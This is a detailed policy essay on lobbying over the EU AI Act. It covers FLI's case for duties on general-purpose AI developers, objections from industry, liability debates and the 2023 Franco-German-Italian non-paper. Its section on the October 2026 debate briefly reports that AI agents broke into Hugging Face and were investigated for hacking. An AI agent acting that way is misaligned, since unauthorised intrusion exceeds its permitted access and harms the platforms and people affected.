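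Catelijne Muller, a lawyer and co-founder of ALLAI, argued in *AIA topics General Purpose AI* (2023) that shifting responsibility downstream would stifle innovation. She wrote that small firms might find the duties too heavy or technically impossible to meet, and that customers would depend on the developer even if it was helpful. One version of the Future of Life Institute's paper describes the burden on small firms in almost the same words.

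The appeal to European independence may be FLI's addition. Muller's version of the argument doesn't mention the developers' nationality, while FLI calls them mainly American in one place and almost exclusively American or Chinese in another. ALLAI also wanted a different remedy from FLI. In *AIA Q&A*, written for a hearing in the German parliament, Muller and Schöppl (2022) warned that a separate definition of general-purpose AI could create loopholes. Muller preferred to apply the ordinary high-risk requirements to any system whose high-risk use was reasonably foreseeable.

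Small technology firms made this argument themselves through the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, whose network covers 45,000 of them. *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, the alliance's paper, listed the requirements that they could not meet. They had no access to the source data, could not write full technical documentation or ensure the accuracy of somebody else's model, and could not guarantee that its developer had managed risk and quality properly. The alliance wanted developers to carry "a fair share of the burden". It also linked the issue to digital sovereignty, because the handful of companies that developed such systems were based outside Europe.

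Citing a letter from three MEPs, the alliance also accused large technology companies of using shell organisations that posed as the voice of start-ups. Both sides claimed to speak for small firms, so lawmakers had to ask who funded each association.

Mozilla, best known for the Firefox browser, agreed that developers of large models should have duties but wanted the companies that build on those models to share them. In Gahntz and Pershan's example, company A retrains company B's model on writing samples that company B never sees, for a use it knows nothing about and so cannot properly test. They wanted company B to handle risk management, design and its own training data as fully as it can, and to undergo an assessment. Company A would test the finished system in realistic conditions and arrange human oversight. They also wanted to exempt open-source models that nobody sells as a commercial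 service, provided the developer publishes the information that customers need.

This support is a reason to take the argument seriously, because none of these organisations had to share FLI's fears about advanced AI to make it. The support is less useful as evidence about costs, because the alliance's members stood to save money and Mozilla develops open-source software itself.

### What FLI's draft articles would have required

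Draft Article 3 defined a general-purpose AI system as one able to perform widely applicable functions, such as translation or image recognition, and to serve several purposes, intended or not. Under a definition based on intention rather than capability, a developer could try to avoid duties by declaring modest intentions. FLI noted that Axel Voss, of the EPP, had suggested a version of its approach in a draft opinion.

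The definition was very broad, with no threshold for size or computing power. FLI's example of a system with multiple purposes was software that can recognise both skin cancer and potholes. A small European company selling such a tool might have fallen under the same rules as OpenAI.

Under draft Article 4a, the developer would have had to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". That wording makes allowance for uses that a developer cannot know about, but FLI did not specify who would decide what was possible. The developer would also have had to assess foreseeable misuse, give customers safety information, keep checking for new risks and register the system in an EU database.

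Under draft Article 4b, a notified body would have had to assess a developer's quality management and technical documents before the developer could put its system on the market. Notified bodies are independent organisations that national authorities approve to check products.

Draft Article 4c set out conditions under which a customer takes on a provider's role, such as substantially modifying a system. FLI wanted such a customer to become a provider alongside the developer. But the draft's second sentence made the developer the provider "unless" one of these conditions applied. A developer's lawyer could have read this as releasing the developer once a customer modified the model, which would have brought back the problem FLI set out to solve.

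On 13 May 2022 France, which then held the Council Presidency, proposed to replace Article 52a with its own Articles 4a to 4c (Council of the EU, *Text de compromis de la présidence*, 2022). FLI already knew that France was considering moving the article to 4a, so the matching article numbers are no evidence of who influenced whom.

| | Article 52a | FLI's draft | French text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's duties | none | accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full; the rest as far as possible | most high-risk requirements, if high-risk use is possible |
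| Check before sale | none | outside assessor | developer's own assessment |
| Way out | not needed | none | exclude high-risk uses in the instructions |
| Small developers | exempt | covered | exempt |

Under the French exemption, a developer had to exclude high-risk uses in good faith. It could not rely on the exclusion if it had sufficient reason to expect misuse, and it had to act if it learned of a significant trend of misuse.

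### A worked example

Whether developers or their customers should do the work is partly a matter of arithmetic. The figures in this example are invented and only show what the answer depends on.

Suppose 200 European downstream companies build high-risk products on one American model. If the Act exempts the developer, each company spends €100,000 on compliance, for a total of €20 million. If the Act imposes duties on the developer, the developer spends €2 million once and each company spends €20,000 on compliance specific to its product, for a total of €6 million.

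The saving comes from doing shared work once instead of 200 times, so it shrinks as the number of customers falls. With N customers, the two arrangements cost the same when:

N × €100,000 = €2,000,000 + N × €20,000

This gives N × €80,000 = €2,000,000, so N = 25. Giving the developer duties is cheaper than exempting it only when there are more than 25 customers.

| Invented case | Total cost if developer is exempt | Total cost if developer has duties |
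|---|---|---|
| 200 customers | €20 million | €6 million |
| 25 customers | €2.5 million | €2.5 million |
| 10 customers | €1 million | €2.2 million |
| 200 customers who each still spend €90,000 | €20 million | €20 million |

When a model has many customers, the developer's work needs to save each of them relatively little to pay for itself. In the last row, it does so once each customer saves more than €10,000.

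A developer would probably pass some of its costs on through higher prices. If it recovered the whole €2 million from its 200 customers, each would pay €10,000 more, bringing its total to €30,000, still far less than €100,000. If the developer absorbed the cost, European firms would save even more, at the expense of an American company.

The result reverses if the developer leaves Europe and nobody replaces its model. Suppose each of the 200 companies earns €150,000 from its product before compliance costs. Together they keep €10 million if the developer is exempt, €26 million if it has duties and absorbs the cost, and nothing if it leaves. On average, the companies gain from the rule as long as the chance of departure is below about 62%. The tolerable risk is lower when the model is worth more to its customers. If each product earns €500,000, the companies keep €80 million with the exemption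 and €96 million with the rule, so the chance of departure must be below about 17% for them to gain.

A €2 million bill alone would be unlikely to drive a large developer out of Europe, but fear of fines or a long wait for an assessor might well delay a launch.

A European developer with only ten customers is in the worst position. If the duties apply to it and it passes on the €2 million, each customer pays €220,000 in all, against €30,000 for customers of the American model. France's exemption for small developers would not have solved this, because the ten customers would have gone back to spending €100,000 each and the American model would still have been cheaper to build on. In this example, the rule helps European firms that use AI but makes it harder for a new European company to sell it.

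In a later appeal for lighter rules, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) cited Commission data to warn that bringing one AI product to market could cost a firm of 50 employees well over €300,000 in compliance. If the example uses €300,000 and keeps the four-fifths saving, placing duties on the developer becomes cheaper once it has nine customers, rather than 25. High compliance costs therefore strengthen FLI's argument, provided that the developer can do most of the compliance work.

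### Industry's objections

Industry groups denied that regulating large AI models could protect European firms. On 27 September 2022, ten associations led by the software trade association BSA urged the EU to reject the plan to cover general-purpose AI. BSA (2022) warned that the plan would impose "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI, damage open-source development and slow the uptake of AI in Europe.

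The associations mainly objected that the Act would shift from regulating risky uses to regulating a whole technology. BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* calls this a fundamental departure from the law's original objective. They gave the example, reported by Tech Monitor, of a tool that extracts information from documents such as university transcripts and government forms. Its developer would have to assess risks in every sector where a customer might use it. The developer would also have to keep monitoring the tool, which might conflict with data protection law.

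Critics of the change had described it correctly. Muller conceded that general-purpose systems might always have to meet the high-risk requirements, even when customers used them for something harmless, but thought this would improve their quality overall. FLI answered that a flaw in one model can spread. A bias against Muslims, for example, could reach news articles, teaching materials and chatbots before anyone noticed. Neither reply removes the extra cost, but they do give a reason to expect more care from the developer of a widely used model than from the maker of a single product.

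Muller also checked, article by article, which high-risk requirements a developer could meet. Only a few looked difficult, mostly details of human oversight that depend on the final use. Muller thought that only the developer could meet some requirements, such as building in the ability to keep logs. This may be too strong for logs, since a customer can record what it sends to a model and what comes back, but it is surely right for documenting the original training data. Muller called the assessment preliminary and did not consider whether anybody could meet the requirements in full.

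BSA's policy director, Matteo Quattrocchi, told Tech Monitor that duties should go to whoever is best placed to deal with a problem. FLI and Mozilla relied on the same principle but disagreed with BSA about how much a developer can do without knowing the final use. That is a factual question, and neither Mozilla's hypothetical example nor Muller's reading of the text as a lawyer could settle it.

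FLI's position was weak on open source because its draft made no exception for volunteers who publish models for free. They may have no income to pay an assessor and cannot know who will download their models. Mozilla sided with industry on this point. Adam Leon Smith, who represented British industry in European work on AI standards, was less worried. He told Tech Monitor that under the French text a developer could avoid the duties by adding a line or two to the licence.

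But if volunteers could escape so easily, large companies could too, and their customers would again bear the full burden. Gahntz and Pershan criticised the exclusion clause for this reason. In *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that some providers were already banning high-risk uses in their terms to limit their duties under the Act. The industry group BSA (2026) was still contesting the issue in September, when it complained that the Commission's draft guidelines would treat general-purpose AI as high-risk unless something prevented every potential high-risk use.

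### An argument that does not need catastrophe

The economic argument does not depend on catastrophic risk, so someone who regards AI as ordinary software can accept every step of it. The harms in FLI's paper are familiar too, such as extremist content, religious bias, leaks of personal data and a chatbot that encouraged suicide. FLI came closest to its larger worries when it said that these systems often surprise their developers, as when GPT-3 unexpectedly learned to write simple computer programs.

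FLI's draft articles went further than the economic argument required. To spare its customers work, a developer has to document its system and pass the information on, but it does not need an outside assessor, and France left that requirement out. FLI argued that European users could trust a system an outsider had checked, but this is more about safety than costs, as is the duty to keep looking for new risks. Both requirements make most sense to someone who expects developers to overlook serious dangers in their own models.

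So FLI probably chose the argument to suit its audience. It put the case for small firms before the harms, and it would almost certainly have wanted duties for developers even if the economic case had weighed against them. Its open letter of March 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which concern for small firms' compliance costs cannot explain. This does not make the argument insincere. FLI credited ALLAI openly, lawmakers could check most of the claims, and advocates normally lead with the reason most likely to persuade.

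The argument's weakness is that it assumes there will be a regulatory burden and addresses only who should carry it. A lawmaker who cares only about small firms' costs could more simply cut the duties for everyone, and one who wants Europe to have its own large models has a reason to spare their developers too. This second objection seemed fairly remote in 2022, because Europe had so few developers to protect. By late 2023, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were asking for that protection.

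## How centre-right lawmakers were approached, and where their support ended

FLI could offer the EPP an economic argument. According to NEWS.am's account of a POLITICO profile, the group played on European fears of American and Chinese technological dominance. The centre-right office closest to FLI's position belonged to Axel Voss, the German EPP member who wrote the Legal Affairs Committee's opinion on the AI Act. Voss wanted duties for developers of general-purpose AI and later worked on a law to help people claim compensation for harm from AI. Most of the EPP appears to have opposed that law.

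### Why competition suits the EPP

Lobbyists tend to adapt their arguments to their audience. In *Framing in Context* (2015), the political scientists Heike Klüver, Christine Mahoney and Marc Opper found that when interest groups lobby the Commission, the aspects of a proposal they stress depend partly on the type of group and partly on which Commission department is handling the proposal. An environmental group, for instance, has reason to say more about jobs when officials responsible for industry are in charge.

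The study examined Commission departments, so applying it to party groups in Parliament is an inference. It seems a safe one, because party groups publish their priorities and lobbyists can learn them just by reading.

The EPP Group's digital policy paper dates from October 2025, so it is better evidence of what the group values now than of what its members thought when FLI arrived in Brussels. Much of it concerns the position of European companies. The group wants a "GDPR-light", a milder version of EU data protection law, for small firms, and presents trustworthy technology made in the EU as a selling point. It also worries about the growing dominance of a few global companies in cloud computing and AI, and asks the Commission to investigate whether AI services should fall under the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest digital platforms.

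The paper also covers fundamental rights, but its passage on privacy goes straight on to the use of data for competitiveness. The paper does not mention human extinction or losing control of AI. It proposes a permanent forum of technology chief executives, researchers and policymakers to guide digital strategy, with no seats for campaign groups.

Lobbyists can present obligations on OpenAI or Google to centre-right lawmakers as a kind of competition policy that would benefit small firms, which every EPP member has at home. It is harder to persuade these lawmakers with arguments about rights, because the resulting obligations often fall on small companies too. Politicians who back rules because of extinction risk have to accept a disputed forecast and defend it to voters who may find it absurd.

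But a lobbyist who argues from the interests of small firms also encourages lawmakers to judge the next proposal by its cost to those firms. FLI's proposal on general-purpose AI would have cost small firms fairly little, since most of the new duties would have fallen on American developers, but other safety rules would cost small firms more.

### Voss's opinion on general-purpose AI

Voss consulted businesses and the public before drafting the Legal Affairs Committee's opinion on the AI Act. The lawyers Arlington, Williams and de la Prida (2022) reported on 2 February 2022, in *Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, that the consultation had opened. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) followed on 2 March. Its *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), by Eva Maydell, also of the EPP, came a day later. EPP members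 thus drafted at least two of the five committee opinions on the Act.

Voss's draft is the one that the Future of Life Institute cited in May 2022 as a version of its own proposal.

The committee approved Voss's opinion by 17 votes to one on 5 September, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022). The final text, the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), deals with general-purpose AI in a new recital, an explanatory paragraph that precedes a law's articles. The recital applies the term to AI systems already on the market that "require further training or the use of a model not provided by the provider". Training such a system after it goes on sale counts as adapting it to a specific purpose.

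The recital describes something like a half-finished product, whereas FLI's definition depended on how many different things a system can do. GPT-3 could already translate and answer questions without further training, so OpenAI's lawyers might have argued that the recital did not describe it.

The JURI opinion gave the original developers a limited set of duties, according to Open Future's *JURI opinion includes GPAI but exempts open source AI systems* (2022). It also exempted open-source AI until someone put it into service or charged for it, including for technical support. The committee justified this with Commission research that put the value of open-source software to the EU economy at €65 billion to €95 billion a year.

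Whoever put an open-source system into service would have taken over the provider's duties, so for open-source models the downstream company would have carried the burden that FLI wanted to share. The committee agreed with FLI that developers should have duties, but disagreed about which developers.

Even so, Voss's support was useful to FLI. Open Future's *IMCO LIBE draft report* notes that the draft by the Act's lead rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, contained no amendments on general-purpose AI. The rapporteurs opposed exempting it in the explanation published with the draft in April (European Parliament, 2022), but they had limited the draft to points on which they could easily agree. FLI could meanwhile point to a centre-right lawmaker who had already proposed something similar and who would have been hard to dismiss as an opponent of business.

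### Did FLI persuade Voss's office?

FLI had time to lobby centre-right lawmakers. It had wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI since the Commission's first draft in 2021, according to the *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022). Brakel and Uuk told an online forum in *AMA* that by the end of January 2022 their two-person EU team had published a position paper on the Act and sent the Commission comments on AI liability. Brakel also wrote that they had tried to engage all the actors in Brussels. Voss's consultation gave them an easy way to submit their views, and his office may well have read them.

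FLI's more visible work began at a hearing in Parliament on 21 March, nearly three weeks after Voss's draft. Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell both argued there for covering general-purpose AI (Jones, 2022, *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*). FLI published its four draft articles in May, so Voss cannot have taken the idea from them.

Voss had also been interested in these problems since before FLI came to Brussels. In October 2020 Parliament adopted, by a large majority, a resolution he had drafted asking for strict liability for high-risk AI, which means that victims do not have to prove fault. In November 2021 another of his drafts warned that dominant technology platforms knew more about people than public authorities did. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence* describes this as a challenge to the sovereignty of nation states.

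There is no known public record of a meeting between FLI and Voss's office before the draft opinion. This is only weak evidence that the two had no contact, because a call or an email to an adviser could easily have gone unrecorded.

FLI most likely found an office that already distrusted the large American platforms, and perhaps helped it with the details. This fits FLI's own account, which says that Voss "suggested" a similar rule and claims no credit for it. ALLAI and the small firms' association were making much the same case, so Voss could have heard it from several groups. An earlier version of the opinion without the amendment, or a statement from Voss crediting FLI, would be much better evidence that FLI persuaded him.

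### Zenner's case for fair competition

Kai Zenner says in *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness* that he has been Voss's head of office since 2017 and has worked on both the AI Act and the AI Liability Directive. His praise of FLI in POLITICO shows that the office knew and valued FLI's work by late 2022, but not where the office's own ideas came from.

In *A law for foundation models* (2023), a personal article not written on behalf of the EPP, Zenner made almost the same argument as FLI about downstream companies. Zenner added that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which few companies could afford, and that a downstream company that failed to comply risked a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

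Zenner supported fairly demanding remedies. Parliament's position of June 2023 required developers of foundation models to identify risks, test their models and document them. Zenner thought it reasonable for independent experts to take part in the testing.

Zenner disagreed with FLI about how many developers the rules should cover. At a 2022 roundtable, Zenner warned that the rules then under discussion would make anyone who worked on an open-source model legally responsible for its effects, according to *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms*. In the 2023 article, Zenner objected that Parliament's text treated large and small developers alike. Zenner argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could afford to comply but their smaller rivals could not, so a rule meant to restrain the leading companies would protect those companies from competition.

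Zenner's solution was to limit the duties to "systemic" foundation models. The Commission would designate them, much as it designates the largest online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. It would consider factors such as the money invested, the computing power used in training, the number of tasks a model can do and how many people use it. Open-source models would qualify only if they had a commercial background and strong financial backing from companies. The Commission could also take a model off the list once others had overtaken it.

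An AI safety group could accept much of this, because the models built with the most computing power are also the ones it fears most. But Zenner was choosing models for their importance in the market, so his approach might miss a dangerous model that a small company had trained cheaply and cover a hugely popular one that was fairly harmless. Zenner also wrote that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, was "not really a good fit" for the AI Act, and that international cooperation and research would be better ways to deal with it.

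### The AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive is a good test of how far this kind of support could reach, because Voss was in charge of it in Parliament and the economic case for it was much less clear.

The Commission proposed the directive in September 2022. Anyone who wants compensation for harm from AI usually has to prove that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused the damage, but the company often holds the evidence. If a bank's software turns down a loan applicant because of their ethnic origin, for example, the applicant sees only the refusal. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that the company's fault led to the system's decision, unless the company showed otherwise.

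Voss became rapporteur on 26 October 2022, according to Parltrack, a website that tracks EU legislation. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reports that in September 2024 Parliament's research service recommended widening the directive. The service saw the directive as filling gaps in EU law on defective products, which does not cover some AI-specific harms, such as discrimination.

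Support in Parliament was already dividing between left and right. At a committee debate in early 2025, Social Democrats and the radical left backed the AI liability directive, while a liberal MEP called it "profoundly unnecessary and even problematic". The MEP had met many stakeholders who wanted the Commission to withdraw it because they believed existing law already covered every known case. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that Voss replied with an argument that ought to have appealed to the centre-right, saying that companies faced 27 different national liability laws and that one European law could bring these together without creating an administrative problem.

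In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Zenner criticised the decision in an article for CEPS. Voss carried on and planned a draft report for June 2025 and a vote of the full Parliament in February 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. But on 20 May 2025 the Internal Market Committee, which was giving an opinion on the directive, voted 32 to 15 to reject it, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*. It asked Voss's committee to do the same.

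The size of that vote suggests that nearly all the EPP members who voted opposed the directive, even though their own colleague was steering it. S&D, the Greens and the Left have about 33% of the seats in the full Parliament, whose balance committees roughly reflect, and the 15 votes for the directive were 32% of those cast. These groups' support for the directive suggests that the 15 votes were theirs, but the totals alone cannot prove it, since some members may have broken with their groups.

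Some people who wanted stronger liability rules also disliked the directive. A study that Parliament published in July 2025 favoured strict liability across the EU and warned that withdrawal would leave Europe with differing national rules. But it also judged the original directive worse than no law, according to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025). A sceptical EPP member could therefore vote against this text without opposing AI regulation.

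The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. On 3 December, Voss's committee declined to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

### Why the same argument stopped working

Concern for small European firms had favoured duties for developers of general-purpose AI, because those developers would do most of the work. Under the liability directive, however, a European recruitment company could face claims over its own mistakes, and so could an employer that used its software badly. Voss's promise of one law in place of 27 was real but uncertain, since national courts would still have decided the cases, and the savings from harmonisation were harder to understand than the risk of being sued.

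Liability rules can also help a small firm if they let it recover money from the developer whose model caused the problem. FLI had complained in a 2022 paper that downstream companies lacked a way to seek redress. But the directive's main purpose was to help victims, and its opponents could describe it simply as a new cost for business.

### The debate of October 2026

A year after the withdrawal, events seemed to strengthen the case for the directive. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, in the summer of 2026, and the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by their agents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

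Benifei and three other MEPs argued that the law had gaps because existing rules did not apply while companies were still researching, testing or developing a model, The New Indian Express reported. The Commission answered that it could enforce the AI Act from the testing phase if a developer lost control of a model in a way that affected the EU market. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), a podcast episode released on 18 October, featured Benifei and FLI's Risto Uuk on the renewed calls for liability rules. FLI had first commented on AI liability more than four years earlier.

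Parliament debated global AI governance on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the S&D group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission for a new proposal. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act covering testing and development. She compared AI companies to makers of phone chargers, who have to pay when their products explode.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member who had helped lead Parliament's work on the AI Omnibus, replied that Socialists and Greens were living on another planet. Kokalari said the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook, parts of which were not yet in force. She added that Europe had to lead in developing AI if it wanted to shape the global rules.

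Voss, a conservative, took a different line from Kokalari. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Voss proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would include mandatory testing before AI systems reach the market, incident reporting and liability requirements. The proposal is close to what many AI safety groups want.

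Kokalari and Voss disagreed less than it may seem, since Voss was talking about international rules. Rules that also bind American and Chinese companies do not put European ones at a disadvantage, so an EPP member can favour strict global safety rules and still oppose new ones for Europe alone. But the United States and China would have to agree to global rules, and until they do, a European politician risks very little by supporting them.

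Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments for the directive's failure, telling MEPs that the Council had been very reluctant and that no agreement was in sight. He pointed to the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive, which, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, will apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Benifei answered that fines under the AI Act punish companies without compensating anyone they have harmed, and that victims would still struggle to prove fault and causation. More EPP votes would have prolonged Voss's work but would not have persuaded the governments.

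### One specialist and 188 votes

Voss had the most freedom when few colleagues cared about the subject. In early 2022 hardly anyone in Parliament had a settled view on general-purpose AI, and colleagues had little reason to contest an opinion that the lead committees could ignore. By 2025 AI regulation had become part of a general argument about Europe's competitiveness. EPP members on other committees had their own business contacts and their own reasons for voting as they did, and no longer needed Voss's guidance.

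Voss can still win when a proposal fits what his group already wants. Parliament adopted his report on copyright and generative AI, which supports licensing and more transparency about training data, as Wolters Kluwer's *Axel Voss' Good Intention* describes. That report also made demands on AI developers, but publishers, musicians and film-makers are a European industry, and the EPP's digital paper praises their contribution to jobs and growth. People who might be harmed by AI have no comparable trade association.

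A safety group that relies on a few friendly specialists is also likely to fall short of votes. Parliament cannot propose laws itself, and a formal request to the Commission for a new one needs 361 votes. With the seats they held in July 2024, S&D, the Greens and the Left have 235 votes and would need another 126. If those came only from the EPP, two-thirds of its 188 members would have to join them. If every liberal joined them, they would still need 49 EPP members, about a quarter of the group.

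## How opponents used European autonomy against the rules in 2023

In 2023 the most effective opponents of rules for large AI models agreed with FLI that Europe relied too heavily on American technology. But they thought European companies should build such models themselves, and that binding duties would stifle those companies before they had grown. By November the governments of France, Germany and Italy had taken up this argument, and the whole AI Act was at risk.

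### The companies' letter

On 30 June 2023, more than 150 executives, including the heads of Siemens and Renault, sent a letter asking the EU to reconsider the duties on all developers of foundation models that Parliament had voted for about two weeks earlier (Shin, 2023, *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’*). Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, had initiated the letter with the chairman of Airbus and a venture investor. O was by then advising Mistral, a Paris start-up about two months old, whose three founders also signed. The list of signatories describes him only as a former minister.

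The *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* warned that the draft law would endanger Europe's "competitiveness and technological sovereignty". Together, the letter and O's other writing argue that Europe needs its own developers because countries with the most powerful language models will gain a decisive economic advantage and also shape culture. They also argue that binding duties weigh most heavily on newcomers, and that all of Europe's developers are newcomers. According to this argument, those developers would move abroad or lose their investors, leaving Europe more dependent on American models than before.

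Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Corporate Europe Observatory that Europe was far more likely to produce applications built on American models than leading developers of its own. If so, the companies that needed protection were the customers, as FLI had argued in 2022. Many signatories, such as Carrefour, Danone and Dr. Oetker, were potential customers but still opposed the draft. They may have feared that the draft would impose duties on them too, since they complained in the letter about costs for companies "developing and implementing" these models.

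The premise about newcomers is sound, and Zenner made the same point about Parliament's text. But it justifies sparing only newcomers from the rules, not OpenAI.

The threat that developers would leave Europe was weaker, because a developer that moved to California would still have to comply to sell its model in Paris. Investors don't seem to have been deterred either. Mistral raised €105 million four weeks after its founding, and Aleph Alpha, its German counterpart, announced $500 million that autumn, while binding duties were still under negotiation. The investors may have been betting that the lobbying would succeed.

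The letter also conceded that safety testing before a model's release must be enforced, and it asked for an expert EU regulator to apply broad principles as the risks became clearer. AI safety groups wanted both, but with the duties written into the law itself.

### FLI's reply

FLI answered the sovereignty argument within weeks. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, wrote that the fate of European AI would depend on investment in computing power, data and talent, not on regulation. They pointed out that London had more AI talent than Paris, Berlin, Madrid and Amsterdam combined, and that OpenAI had 25 times the advanced computing capacity of the entire United Kingdom.

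These figures make it hard to blame the AI Act for Europe's weakness, since the Act did not yet exist, but they don't prove that it would do no harm. Investors consider the rules they expect a company to face, so regulation can affect investment, and it could still worsen the position of a country that already has little computing power.

Brakel and Uuk also argued that a clear division of duties would help European companies switch to European suppliers once those suppliers had matured. If every developer has to supply similar information about its model, a customer can compare models and replace one without starting its compliance work from scratch. FLI wanted to avoid the lock-in that Europe already had in cloud computing. This is plausible, although a customer would still have to test the new model, and few would switch to one that was worse or more expensive.

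Another request in the same paper fits badly with European independence. FLI wanted developers to run "know your customer" checks, as banks do. Developers would record what each customer planned to do with the model, check regularly that the customer kept to this, and restrict or withdraw access if they found a risk. This makes sense as a defence against misuse, but it would have required American companies to monitor European ones. FLI saw part of the problem and wanted the checks to protect trade secrets.

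### The comparison with aviation

Finally, FLI argued that strict rules could help Europeans build a global brand for trustworthy AI. It cited commercial aviation, where Brakel and Uuk said heavy regulation cut fatality risk by 83% between 1998 and 2008 while passenger traffic grew by 5% a year.

FLI gives no source for these figures. The 83% matches what the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of American regulators and the aviation industry, has published for flights in the United States. The 5% is close to the growth of world traffic over that decade, and American traffic grew more slowly. FLI seems to have combined an American safety record with a worldwide growth rate. Even taken at face value, the figures imply that deaths fell by about 72%, less than the 83% fall in risk per kilometre, because traffic that grows by 5% a year is 63% higher after ten years.

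The American partnership also relied heavily on measures that airlines and manufacturers adopted voluntarily, so its record is weak evidence for binding rules. It is also weak evidence for self-regulation, because those measures built on decades of strict certification.

The comparison supports the modest claim that a heavily regulated industry can become safer and grow at the same time. It cannot show that regulation caused the growth, because fares and incomes also affect growth. It is not very encouraging for newcomers, since Boeing and Airbus dominate the market for large airliners. Airbus broke into that market with decades of government support, which fits FLI's advice about investment better than its advice about branding.

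### Two start-ups and their governments

Mistral had only 22 employees but unusually good access. A little over two months after its founding, its representatives met Roberto Viola, who heads the Commission department responsible for the AI Act. President Emmanuel Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce it the next. Such direct testimony of influence is rare, though Polu had reason to be proud of it and did not say which announcement he meant.

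O's views had changed. As a minister in 2022, O had called for more regulation, even if that meant different rules in Europe and the United States. A year later, O wrote that Parliament's text would effectively ban European language models. France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying former colleagues in government, and French senators criticised what they saw as a conflict of interest. Fortune (2023) reported that FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told O on X that former officeholders should keep out of politics connected with their old jobs.

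Germany's entire cabinet met Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, at its retreat in August 2023. In lobbying papers obtained by LobbyControl, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications of AI and leave the models alone. Microsoft and OpenAI had made the same case to the EU, but it sounded different coming from a company that Germany hoped would compete with them.

The German government took up this argument. Its digital minister, Volker Wissing, said that Europe had to regulate applications instead of technology if it wanted to play in the top AI league, according to The Decoder. Economics minister Robert Habeck had said at an October meeting with French and Italian officials and industry representatives that Europe's future competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe.

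### The November paper

Until then the negotiators had been moving towards a compromise. Parliament and Spain, which held the Council Presidency, favoured light duties for most foundation models and stricter ones for the most capable. The stricter duties would have required developers to try to break their models' safeguards before release and accept outside audits afterwards (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Google wanted the negotiators to reject the stricter tier.

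At a meeting of a Council technical committee on 9 November, several governments opposed any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss (Taylor Wessing, 2023). On 17 November, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the German and French industry federations had also written to the negotiators to oppose the two tiers.

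Italy, France and Germany then set out their position in a "non-paper", an informal document that states circulate during negotiations. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The only mandatory requirement would be for each developer to publish a model card, a document describing its model's abilities, limits and results in tests for bias and security. Companies could report breaches of the code, but there would be no sanctions at first. The EU could introduce them only if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches, and after a further impact assessment.

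The governments wanted to see the emergence of European companies that could "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI". But the rules they proposed were just as light for OpenAI and Google as for Mistral. If they had only wanted to protect newcomers, they could have accepted the two tiers and argued about the threshold between them.

Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023) gives one reason why the three governments did not support strict rules for large providers only. They feared that customers would trust smaller European providers less and buy elsewhere. In saying so, they conceded much of FLI's case that safety is a selling point, because customers would react this way only if they valued the rules. The governments may also have hoped that Mistral and Aleph Alpha would soon be large enough to face the stricter rules.

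Axel Voss, the EPP member who had earlier supported duties for developers, rejected the proposal. He added that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and the information developers provide.

### The safety groups' campaign

AI safety groups mostly replied by appealing to European interests. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* argued that the non-paper would regulate small European businesses while leaving the large, mostly American developers to regulate themselves. Daniel Privitera, who headed KIRA, a German centre on AI risks, said in an interview with Visser (2023), in *AI Act*, that letting American developers write their own rules would harm Europe. He wanted strict rules only for the strongest models.

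On 21 November, the Future of Life Institute's *Miles Apart* (2023) compared the non-paper with rival proposals. It found that the non-paper contained the fewest provisions on these models and fell below even the standard of a recent White House executive order. The comparison was clever because the three governments could hardly claim to be defending European values with weaker safeguards than Washington's.

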